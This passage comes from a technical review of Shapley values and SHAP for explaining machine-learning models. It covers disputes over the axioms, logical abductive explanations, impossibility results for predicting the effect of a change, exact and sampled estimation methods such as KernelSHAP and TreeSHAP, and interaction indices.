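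Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy by Frye and colleagues, who give up symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If a program calculates the Fahrenheit reading from the Celsius one, Celsius must come before Fahrenheit, and the scores become 12 for Celsius, 0 for Fahrenheit and 4 for heart rate. Kumar and colleagues also expect the copy to stop affecting the other features' scores, but heart rate still gets 4 instead of the 3 it gets without the copy. Its score returns to 3 only if the copy always comes last.

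The *null-player* axiom is the easiest to defend, since a feature that never changes v should get no credit. But a feature can also score zero while changing the worth of many coalitions, if its positive and negative contributions cancel out.

*Linearity* means that if a prediction is the average of two models' predictions, each feature's score is the average of its scores in the two models. This is convenient for ensembles. Kumar and colleagues object that adding two games usually has no meaning and that the axiom suits only models whose features have separate, additive effects.

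They support the objection with a rival rule that gives null players zero and splits the total equally among the other players, which satisfies every axiom except linearity. For the linear model 5x₁ + x₂, with inputs that average zero, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 5 and 1, while the rival rule gives 3 and 3. Kumar and colleagues accept that linearity is necessary here. But the Shapley value can be just as uninformative when a model multiplies its inputs. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, and the inputs are independent and average zero. If either input is missing, the expected output is zero, so the two inputs share the credit equally. At (10, 0.1) the output is 1 and each input gets 1/2, even though raising the first input by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output and raising the second by 1 adds 10.

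Young's theorem replaces linearity with strong monotonicity and still arrives at the Shapley value, so rejecting linearity does not remove the case for it. Strong monotonicity requires that a player's share not fall if none of its marginal contributions fall. This is a reasonable requirement for features, and the rival rule violates it. If the linear model changes to 5x₁ + 3x₂, the first input contributes what it did before, but its score under the rival rule rises from 3 to 4. Someone who wants a different rule therefore has to give up more than linearity. Supporters of the core, a set of allocations that give every coalition at least its own worth, do so for the sake of stability.

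*Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) objects more broadly that the Shapley framework implicitly assumes additive worth and that analysts rarely check this. In a winner-takes-all game, for example, a coalition is worth as much as its best member. If two features are worth 10 and 6 alone, they are worth 10 together, and their Shapley values are 7 and 3. The paper proposes learning a transformation of the coalition values that makes them approximately additive, which here would give scores close to 10 and 6. The definition of the Shapley value doesn't assume additivity, since it applies to every game. But the scores 7 and 3, though a correct division of 10, don't show that the weaker feature is worth 6 alone.

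### Does the game matter more than the rule?

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the choice of value function matters more than the axioms under debate. The axioms govern how a rule combines the coalitions' values, but they can't establish whether those values describe the model well, and no rule can correct a badly chosen value function. For example, interventional and conditional scores follow the same axioms but can differ for features the model doesn't use.

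In their view, efficiency is the only axiom that matters for interpreting models, because it ties the scores to the quantity being studied. They suggest that SHAP is appealing mainly because its scores add up to the prediction, and less because of the particular way it averages.

Efficiency alone doesn't determine a rule, though. Crediting each player with its marginal contribution in a single fixed order is also efficient, and in the patient game it gives (10, 0, 6) or (0, 10, 6), depending on which temperature comes first. Averaging over all orders is a sensible default when there is no reason to prefer one. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe equal weighting as the maximum-entropy choice, the one that assumes least about the order.

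The rule for dividing credit can matter a great deal. Shapley effects can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the same measure of explained variance but divide it differently, and they give the ignored feature exactly zero. In this case, the analyst can fix the problem by changing the rule.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

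Another line of criticism compares Shapley values with logical explanations. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction regardless of the other features, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three abductive explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

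Researchers in formal explainability call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give zero to relevant features and more to irrelevant ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ alone guarantees it, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. Yet the Shapley value of x₁ is 0, while that of x₂ is 0.25.

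The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. x₁ adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The irrelevant x₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets the whole 0.25 difference between the prediction and the average. The interventional and conditional games agree here because the inputs are independent.

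Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, present a classifier in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. It has four binary inputs and returns 1 only when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. For the case (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. Changing any one of the last three inputs would change the result, while changing x₁ would not. Yet x₁ scores 0.172 and each of the others scores −0.120. Fixing x₁ at 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, and fixing the other three at 0 then lowers it to 0.

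The signs of the scores are informative here, because x₁ = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely and the prediction is 0. But someone who ranks features by the absolute value of their scores would still put x₁ first. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs at each of the 16 possible combinations of input values, and also found cases where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

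| Conflict between score and relevance | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.16% |

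The conflicts are much rarer per case than per function. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, unlike models trained on real data, so the percentages don't show how often users of SHAP encounter the problem. The problem can also occur in larger models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of binary inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score whenever there are at least four features. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a model with continuous inputs and outputs in which the relevant feature scores zero.

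None of these examples violates the axioms. A feature is "irrelevant" in this sense if the prediction doesn't depend on it once certain other features are fixed, but the model may still use it heavily for other inputs. In the two-input example, changing x₂ changes the output by 2 whenever x₁ = 0. The Shapley values divide up the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.75, while the abductive explanation identifies what guarantees an output of 1. The examples do, however, refute a common reading of the scores, that a feature with a larger score did more to determine the prediction.

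### A game without these counterexamples

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explaining models are fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the value function, which supports Il Idrissi and colleagues' view that the game matters most. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement that sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise.

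The scores become (1, 0) in the two-input example and (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the four-input example. For the loan applicant, credit score and bank balance get 5/12 each, while age and purpose get 1/12 each. The counterexamples disappear because adding a feature can never remove a guarantee. Marginal contributions are therefore never negative and can't cancel out, so a feature scores zero only if it never helps to complete a guarantee.

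The new game leaves out much of what the old one measured. Its scores always add up to 1, so they don't show how large the output is or in which direction a feature pushes it. A set of features that keeps the prediction the same for 99% of inputs still gets a value of 0. If the output is a number, the analyst also has to decide how small a change counts as no change.

Checking a guarantee over every possible input can be very slow for complex models. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, can check it over a sample instead. With continuous data, sampling brings back a problem that conditional scores have. If no other row in the sample shares a feature's exact value, that feature alone appears to guarantee the prediction, whatever the model does.

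Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 images of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), average similarity ranged from 0 on the digits to 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. They describe these results as essentially no correlation, which overstates the disagreement on the simpler datasets. The comparison also can't show which ranking is more useful, because the two programs measure different things.

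Biradar and colleagues calculate scores directly from the list of abductive explanations. One measure counts the explanations that contain a feature, which gives all four of the loan applicant's features a score of 1. Another gives more weight to shorter explanations, so age and purpose get 1/2 while credit score and bank balance get 1. Both measures give irrelevant features a score of zero.

### Predicting the effect of a change

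People who receive an unwanted decision often want to know what to change. Kumar and colleagues show why Shapley values may not help, using a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input's Shapley value is the difference, 2. Any change to x would lower the output, but someone might take the high positive value as a reason to increase x.

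*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem. Its theorem covers every method that is efficient, which the paper calls complete, and linear in the sense that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the case.

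Three one-input models illustrate the proof. With the case x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, efficiency requires the score to be f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output when x is below 0.8 | Output when x is 0.8 or more | Score at x = 1 | Near x = 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x | x | 1 | rises with x |
| Q | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | falls as x rises |
| R | 1 − 0.25x | x | 0 | rises with x |

P and Q have the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input, while P and R have different scores but behave identically near x = 1. Efficiency makes the score depend on the output at the baseline, which need not be related to the model's behaviour near x = 1. The same construction works with more features when the models depend on only one of them, because linearity reduces the problem to a single input.

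The theorem has two main conditions. The feature must be able to vary around the case, with some of the baseline data lying outside the range of interest. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which of two local behaviours a model has. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst-case success rate for each kind of model and show that the two rates add up to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing.

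This is a worst-case result, and someone who knows more about the model can do better. If the model is known to be linear, for example, the scores do reveal the effect of a change. The researchers also looked at average performance, using a simple family of randomly drawn curves. The sign of the score disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they used each method to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, such as taking the model's slope, did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

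Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly by running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change to ten pixels of a watermark can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

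### What people make of the scores

The studies that Kumar and colleagues review provide little evidence that SHAP improves decisions. In a 2019 study with human participants, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many misunderstood the scores but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

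People may also accept scores because they match their expectations. Passi and Jackson studied a corporate data-science team and saw managers call a model useful because its most important features fitted their business intuitions. That study concerned feature-importance lists in general. An explanation can do harm even when its mathematics is correct, if plausible scores make people more confident in a model without helping them find its errors.

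Kumar and colleagues also question whether people want credit divided at all. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If v is 1 when the known factors ensure long wings and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The ranking matches people's preference, but the scores don't show that only the temperature was necessary.

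Economists describe the same game with gloves. One player has a right glove, two others each have a left glove, and a pair sells for $12. The Shapley value gives $8 to the owner of the right glove and $2 to each of the others. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, suspected that many people would find this unfair, and developed X-SHAP, a program to justify such divisions. It splits a game into simpler ones in which some players contribute nothing and the rest contribute equally. In the glove game, the two owners of each possible pair share $12 equally, and a third game then takes $4 from each of the three players because the sale has been counted twice. The amounts divided in these simpler games are the Harsanyi dividends, so X-SHAP explains the result to the players with the same decomposition that is usually used to prove the Shapley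 value unique.

The researchers showed 630 people Shapley divisions of money in six three-player games. Each person rated the fairness of two divisions from 1 to 7, with a different type of explanation each time. The six types included X-SHAP's full explanation, its simpler games without the text, a general description of the Shapley value, and no explanation. Thirty-five people rated each combination of game and explanation type.

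With the full X-SHAP explanation, the average rating was 5.32, significantly higher than with every other type of explanation except X-SHAP's simpler games without text. In an earlier test with 120 people, Shapley divisions of two very simple games averaged 5.76 and 5.83, while divisions that paid only the players who contributed nothing averaged 2.50 and 2.13. People therefore seem to accept the symmetry and null-player axioms when a game makes them obvious. They were less convinced by games that required subtracting money, as the glove game does.

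The study measured whether people accept a division of money after hearing an argument for it, not whether they understand a model better. There is also evidence that people don't naturally divide payments according to the Shapley value. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) note in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* that the core can predict people's divisions better in behavioural studies.

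### What a score allows someone to conclude

Any conclusion drawn from a Shapley value has to refer to the chosen game. With a fixed baseline, for example, a lender could say that, averaged over all orders of adding the features, income accounts for 6 of the 16 points that separate an applicant from the reference applicant. This would not imply that removing income lowers the model's output by 6 points, or that earning more would raise it.

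A nonzero baseline or interventional score, if calculated exactly, proves that the model uses the feature, but a nonzero conditional score does not. A score of zero shows that a feature has no effect on v only if adding features never lowers the value of a coalition, or never raises it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Effects that cancel out could also produce such values.

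The score also describes only one trained model. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. If two models rely on the features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change between them. An analyst who wants to draw conclusions about the data can train several models, compare their scores and treat features whose order changes between models as tied.

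For many practical questions, another calculation gives a more direct answer.

| Question | Calculation |
|---|---|
| How much of the difference from a reference case does each feature account for? | Shapley values with that case as the baseline |
| What happens if one feature is unavailable? | Leave-one-out |
| Would raising this feature raise the output? | Running the model with higher values |
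| Which features guarantee this prediction? | Abductive explanations |

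## How are Shapley values computed when there are too many coalitions?

An exact calculation from the definition needs the worth of all 2ⁿ coalitions for n players. The patient game has 8 coalitions, a model with 20 features has about a million, and a prompt split into 64 sentences has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. With many more than 20 players, analysts either use a model whose structure allows a shortcut or estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. The core has the same problem, since it requires a linear program with one constraint per coalition.

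The total computation is the number of calls to v multiplied by the computation per call. With a fixed baseline, each call runs the model once. With an interventional average over 50 rows of data, each call runs it 50 times, and in a retraining game each call requires a full training run. Most research on estimation focuses on reducing the number of calls and treats the computation per call as fixed.

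### Which models allow an exact calculation

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A *#P-hard* problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proved that when features are independent, calculating SHAP scores is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average output. One direction of this equivalence follows from efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. A fast way to find the scores is therefore also a fast way to find the average. The average is easy to calculate for linear regression and decision trees, but it is #P-hard for logistic regression, even though that model is only a linear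 formula passed through an S-shaped curve.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared several value functions and found that whether the calculation is feasible can depend on which one is used.

| Model | Baseline and interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that output a number | Polynomial | Polynomial if features are independent, but NP-hard for the distribution of an actual dataset |
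| Tree ensembles that output a class | Intractable | Intractable |
| Neural networks | Intractable | Intractable |

Tree ensembles appear twice because linearity helps only with those that output a number. These ensembles add up their trees' outputs, so a program can score each tree separately and add up the scores. Ensembles that output a class take a vote, so adding up the trees' scores doesn't give the right answer. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) found the same difference between regression and classification for models that add up one function per feature.

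The difficulty also arises when valuing training examples instead of input features. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) proves that this can be #P-hard for a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier. For weighted nearest-neighbour regression with squared-error loss, just writing down an exact value can take exponentially many bits.

These are worst-case results about exact values. For a particular neural network, *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates provable bounds on the exact scores. Shapley values can also be estimated for any game, but Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that guaranteeing a small error relative to the true value is itself NP-hard.

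### Sampling joining orders

*Permutation sampling* applies the definition of the Shapley value to a random sample of orders. The program draws an order, adds the players one at a time, and calls v after each addition to find that player's marginal contribution. After m orders, each player's estimate is the average of its m contributions.

The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error (the *standard error*) is the standard deviation of the player's marginal contributions divided by the square root of the number of sampled orders. In the patient game, the Celsius reading contributes 10, 10, 0, 0, 16 and 0 in the six orders. These numbers have a standard deviation of 6.3, so 100 random orders estimate the true value of 6 with a standard error of 0.63. Reducing that to 0.063 takes 10,000 orders.

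A better choice of orders can reduce the error without extra calls. One simple method is to follow each order with its reverse. For the Celsius reading, the three possible pairs average 5, 5 and 8, much closer to 6 than the separate contributions are. The variance of a pair's average is 2, compared with 20 for the average of two independent orders.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why pairing works in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any game is the sum of an *even* part, which gives a coalition and its complement (all the other players) the same value, and an *odd* part, which gives them opposite values. Reversing an order changes the sign of every marginal contribution in the even part, so that part has no effect on the Shapley value. Averaging over an order and its reverse cancels the even part exactly, while sampling orders independently leaves it in as noise. But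 pairing does not always help, because it also halves the number of independent samples.

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes methods that choose each new order based on the earlier ones. With one of these methods, kernel herding, the error can fall in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m under certain conditions. Choosing the orders takes time that grows with m², so the method is most useful when calls to v are slow.

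### A budget for 64 players

With 64 players, 100 orders produce 6,400 marginal contributions for each input. Consecutive contributions in an order share a call, and every order starts and ends with the same two coalitions, so the program needs at most 100 × 63 + 2 = 6,302 calls. The standard error of each player's score is a tenth of the standard deviation of that player's contributions.

This takes about six seconds if each call takes a thousandth of a second, which is realistic for a small model, and an hour and three quarters if each call takes one second. Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing.

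Suppose the 64 players are sentences in a 2,000-token prompt to a large language model, and the program deletes the absent ones. Coalitions drawn in this way contain half the text on average, so the model has to process about 6.3 million input tokens to explain one response. If v depends on a newly generated 500-token answer, the model also has to generate about 3.2 million tokens, and averaging five answers per coalition to reduce randomness multiplies that by five. This is practical for a few important responses, but explaining 1,000 responses would take 6.3 million calls even with one answer per coalition.

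Treating paragraphs instead of sentences as the players would reduce the number of calls, but it would also change the game. With 16 paragraphs, 100 orders need only 1,502 calls. Games with thousands of players, such as training examples or neurons, usually need other shortcuts, including truncated sampling, estimation during a single training run and bandit sampling.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP in 2017, turns the calculation into a regression. It approximates the game by an additive one, in which each player i has a fixed worth βᵢ and a coalition is worth v(no players) plus the sum of its members' βs. The fit has to be exact for the empty coalition and the full set. For the other coalitions, it minimises the squared error with these weights:

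$$\mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the best-fitting βs are exactly the Shapley values. In the patient game all six intermediate coalitions have a weight of 1/3, so the problem is to choose a, b and c that add up to 16 and minimise

$$(a-10)^2+(b-10)^2+c^2+(a+b-10)^2+(a+c-16)^2+(b+c-16)^2$$

The solution is (6, 6, 4). These coefficients are the exact Shapley values, although they fit the game poorly. They predict a combined value of 12 for the two temperature readings, but the actual value is 10.

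KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to that sample. Each call helps estimate every player's score, whereas in permutation sampling it helps estimate only the scores of the player who has just joined and the one who joins next. If the game is additive, the scores are exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the βs. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a study of how adjectives affect language models, used KernelSHAP because it had 100 adjectives as players.

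In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) could not prove that the method is unbiased, so they built a version that is. In tests on three datasets, the original's bias was negligible and its estimates varied much less than the unbiased version's. They also paired each sampled coalition with its complement. On four datasets, the original method without pairing needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as it did with pairing to reach the same accuracy. The unbiased version without pairing needed 90 to 17,000 times as many as the original with pairing.

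### TreeSHAP

Decision trees allow an exact calculation because each leaf (an end point of the tree) forms a very simple game. A case reaches a leaf by meeting a series of conditions, and the tree's output is the sum of the leaves' contributions. Because Shapley values are linear, a program can calculate them for each leaf and add them up.

Suppose a leaf adds 20 points to a patient's risk score if temperature is above 38 °C and heart rate is above 100. The patient meets both conditions. In the training data, 20% of patients meet the first, and half of those also meet the second. The most common version of TreeSHAP, called *path-dependent*, replaces an absent feature's condition with the proportion of training cases that meet it:

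| Features present | Value of the leaf |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Temperature | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| Heart rate | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Both | 20 |

Temperature adds 8 or 16, depending on the order, so it gets 12 points from this leaf. Heart rate adds 2 or 10, so it gets 6. Every feature not on the path to the leaf is a null player and gets nothing, even if the model has thousands of features.

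A longer path has many coalitions, but each coalition's value is still a product with one factor per feature. The sum over all coalitions of a given size is therefore one coefficient of a polynomial, as *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes, and multiplying out the polynomial is much faster than listing the coalitions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that, for T trees with L leaves each and M features, running time is proportional to TLM2ᴹ with brute force and TLD² with TreeSHAP, where D is the depth of the deepest tree. With 64 features and a depth of 6, M2ᴹ is about 10²¹ and D² is 36.

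The scores are exact for the path-dependent game, but that game depends on how the tree's splits are arranged, so two trees that always give the same output can get different explanations, as Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) point out in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. The interventional version avoids this problem but takes longer because it compares the case with a set of background rows.

Wettenstein and colleagues also found a faster way to do the path-dependent calculation. A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution when every other player joins independently with probability p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. In the example, temperature contributes 8 + 8p, which averages 12. For any leaf, the contribution is a polynomial in p, and evaluating it at eight well-chosen points gives the exact average if the path has no more than 16 different features. Eight points were also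 enough in practice for deeper trees. On 12 benchmark models, the method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and its developers have merged it into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models.

### Explainers that learn to predict the scores

Sampling methods start again for every input. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) instead train a neural network that takes an input and returns all its Shapley values at once. At each training step, the network outputs scores for an input, and the program measures how well those scores predict v for randomly drawn coalitions, using KernelSHAP's weights. Over many inputs, the network learns to minimise this error, so training does not require correct Shapley values. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes making the scores efficient either by adjusting them so that they add up correctly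 or by penalising the network when they don't.

*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains the network on rough estimates from a sampling method that needs little compute. A single estimate may be far from the true score, but if the errors average to zero, the network can learn the true scores from many inputs.

A learned explainer moves most of the computation to the training stage. If training took a million calls to v, the explainer would use fewer calls overall than a budget of 6,302 per input after about 160 inputs. This suits a system that explains thousands of similar predictions a day. But no individual explanation is guaranteed to be accurate, and the network may be wrong about inputs unlike those it was trained on.

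### Newer estimators at equal budgets

Musco and Witter modified KernelSHAP to sample coalitions according to their *leverage scores*, a standard measure of how much one data point can influence a regression. They found that these scores give every coalition size the same total weight. With 64 players, KernelSHAP draws about 21% of its coalitions from those with 1 or 63 members, while leverage sampling draws about 3%. They also proved that a number of calls roughly proportional to n log n is enough for a good fit. The accuracy of the resulting Shapley values depends on how close the game is to additive.

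Error here is the squared error of the estimates divided by the squared size of the true scores. With ten calls per player on data about US communities, it averaged 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the improved version in the SHAP library, and 0.014 for leverage sampling. An error of 0.014 means the estimates were typically off by about 12% of the overall size of the scores.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines regression with sampling. The method fits a simpler model of the game, called a *proxy*, to the sampled coalitions and calculates the proxy's Shapley values exactly. The proxy can be a tree ensemble, for example. The method then uses sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the game and the proxy, and adds the two results, which linearity allows. A better proxy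 leaves a smaller difference, so the sampling adds less noise. With 40 calls per player, the average error over eight datasets was 0.00014 with a tree proxy, 0.00046 with leverage sampling, 0.00088 with KernelSHAP and 0.0015 with permutation sampling. However, for all datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was itself a tree ensemble, which gives a tree proxy an advantage.

Fumagalli and colleagues included two neural networks in their tests. Their method, OddSHAP, uses a tree proxy to find the most important interactions, then fits a regression only to the odd part of the game. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of permutation sampling's, with about 100 calls per player, which is also what the 64-player budget allows.

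| Method | Text network, 14 players | Image network, 16 players | Synthetic data, 60 players | Crime data, 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leverage sampling | 12% | 29% | 20% | 28% |
| Tree proxy alone | 58% | 38% | 38% | 196% |
| Tree proxy with correction | 5% | 8% | 7% | 21% |
| OddSHAP | 7% | 11% | 1% | 5% |

Permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of calls, so on the 60-player game it would need about five times as many calls to match leverage sampling and about 80 times as many to match OddSHAP. On the two neural networks, the corrected proxy did slightly better than OddSHAP. OddSHAP's large lead on the two larger games may not carry over to a language model with 64 players, because both of those games explain tree models.

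Another method in the same tests assumes that there are no interactions among five or more players. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on a cancer dataset with a tree model, but 35 times as high on the text network. Assumptions that suit tree models can therefore fail badly on neural networks.

With very few calls, an uncorrected proxy can be the best choice. Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX, a tree-based method designed with language models in mind, is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five calls per player, or 320 calls for 64 players. With more calls, KernelSHAP is more accurate, because a proxy that cannot represent the game has some error however many calls are used. *ShaplEIG* (2026) takes another approach for games where calls must be kept few. It applies Bayesian experimental design, using the results so far to choose the next coalition.

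Analysts can compare many of these methods with shapiq, an open-source library that calculates Shapley values and interactions. *shapiq* (2024) describes 100 benchmark games, which range from explaining single predictions to explaining how an algorithm clusters data. No method was best for all of them, so analysts should test a few on a game that is similar to their own but small enough to solve exactly, such as one with 14 players, which has 16,384 coalitions.

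### Uncertainty and convergence

Estimated scores can add up to the right total and still be wrong. Permutation sampling gives the right total after a single sampled order, and KernelSHAP constrains its scores to add up correctly. Satisfying efficiency is therefore no evidence that the estimates have converged. Efficiency is a useful check on exact algorithms, where a wrong total reveals rounding errors, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses this check to compare programs for tree models.

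A better check is to report a standard error for each score. In permutation sampling this is the standard deviation of the player's contributions divided by √m. For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee calculate several independent estimates from smaller samples, measure how much they vary, and scale the variance down to the full sample size.

They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is less than a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This rule can also be used to forecast how many orders to sample. If there are 64 players, and the most variable player's contributions have a standard deviation of half that gap, a 1% threshold requires about (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 orders, or about 157,500 calls. Sampling only 100 orders would leave a standard error of 5% of the gap, which may be enough to identify the most important sentences in a prompt but not to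 rank sentences with similar scores.

An analyst who ranks two features needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. In the patient game, the Celsius reading scores 2 points more than heart rate. After ten random orders, the standard error of that difference is 2.4, so a program could easily rank them the wrong way round.

Randomness in a language model's answers adds more noise. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows that if the noise in each value of v is independent, every measured marginal contribution has twice the noise variance of a single value, which makes small scores especially hard to estimate. Suppose 64 sentences share a total of 1, so the average score is 0.016, and the noise in v has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 orders, this noise alone gives each score a standard error of 0.014, almost as large as the average score. Storing and reusing one answer per coalition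 does not remove the noise.

The choice of reference cases also adds uncertainty to interventional scores. *The Explanation Game* (2019) calculates a separate set of Shapley values for each reference case and computes a confidence interval from the variation among them. If these values are themselves estimated by sampling, the interval also covers the sampling error.

None of these intervals measures bias, and a proxy or learned explainer can give nearly the same wrong answer every time. To detect bias, an analyst can estimate the Shapley values for a few inputs by sampling many permutations, then check whether the faster method's scores fall within the resulting confidence intervals.

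## What does one score per player hide about interactions?

Even exact Shapley values leave out information. A game with three players has seven dividends, and the Shapley value reduces them to three scores, so many different games have the same scores. With 20 players, about a million dividends become 20 scores.

The table compares the patient game with two others. In the additive game, each feature adds a fixed number of points regardless of the other features. In the pairs game, no feature is worth anything alone, but every pair has a positive dividend.

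| Coalition | Patient game | Additive game | Pairs game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Celsius) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B (Fahrenheit) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| C (heart rate) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| AB | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| AC | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| BC | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| ABC | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Shapley values | (6, 6, 4) | (6, 6, 4) | (6, 6, 4) |

A and B duplicate each other in the patient game, work independently in the additive game and need a partner in the pairs game. The scores don't show these differences, which matter in practice because they change how much the output falls if A is missing. It falls by 0 points in the patient game, 6 in the additive game and 12 in the pairs game.

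### Scoring pairs as well as players

The *interaction* between players i and j, when the players in T are already present, is the amount by which j's presence changes i's marginal contribution:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

In the patient game, the interaction between A and B is 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 without heart rate and 16 − 16 − 16 + 0 = −16 with it. As with dividends, negative values indicate redundancy and positive values indicate synergy. The interaction between A and C is 6 without the Fahrenheit reading and 0 with it.

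An *interaction index* combines these numbers into one score for each group of players, usually up to a maximum size. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that the usual four axioms no longer determine a unique index once groups receive scores. Each index therefore needs a further condition.

The *Shapley interaction index* averages a pair's interactions in the same way that the Shapley value averages marginal contributions:

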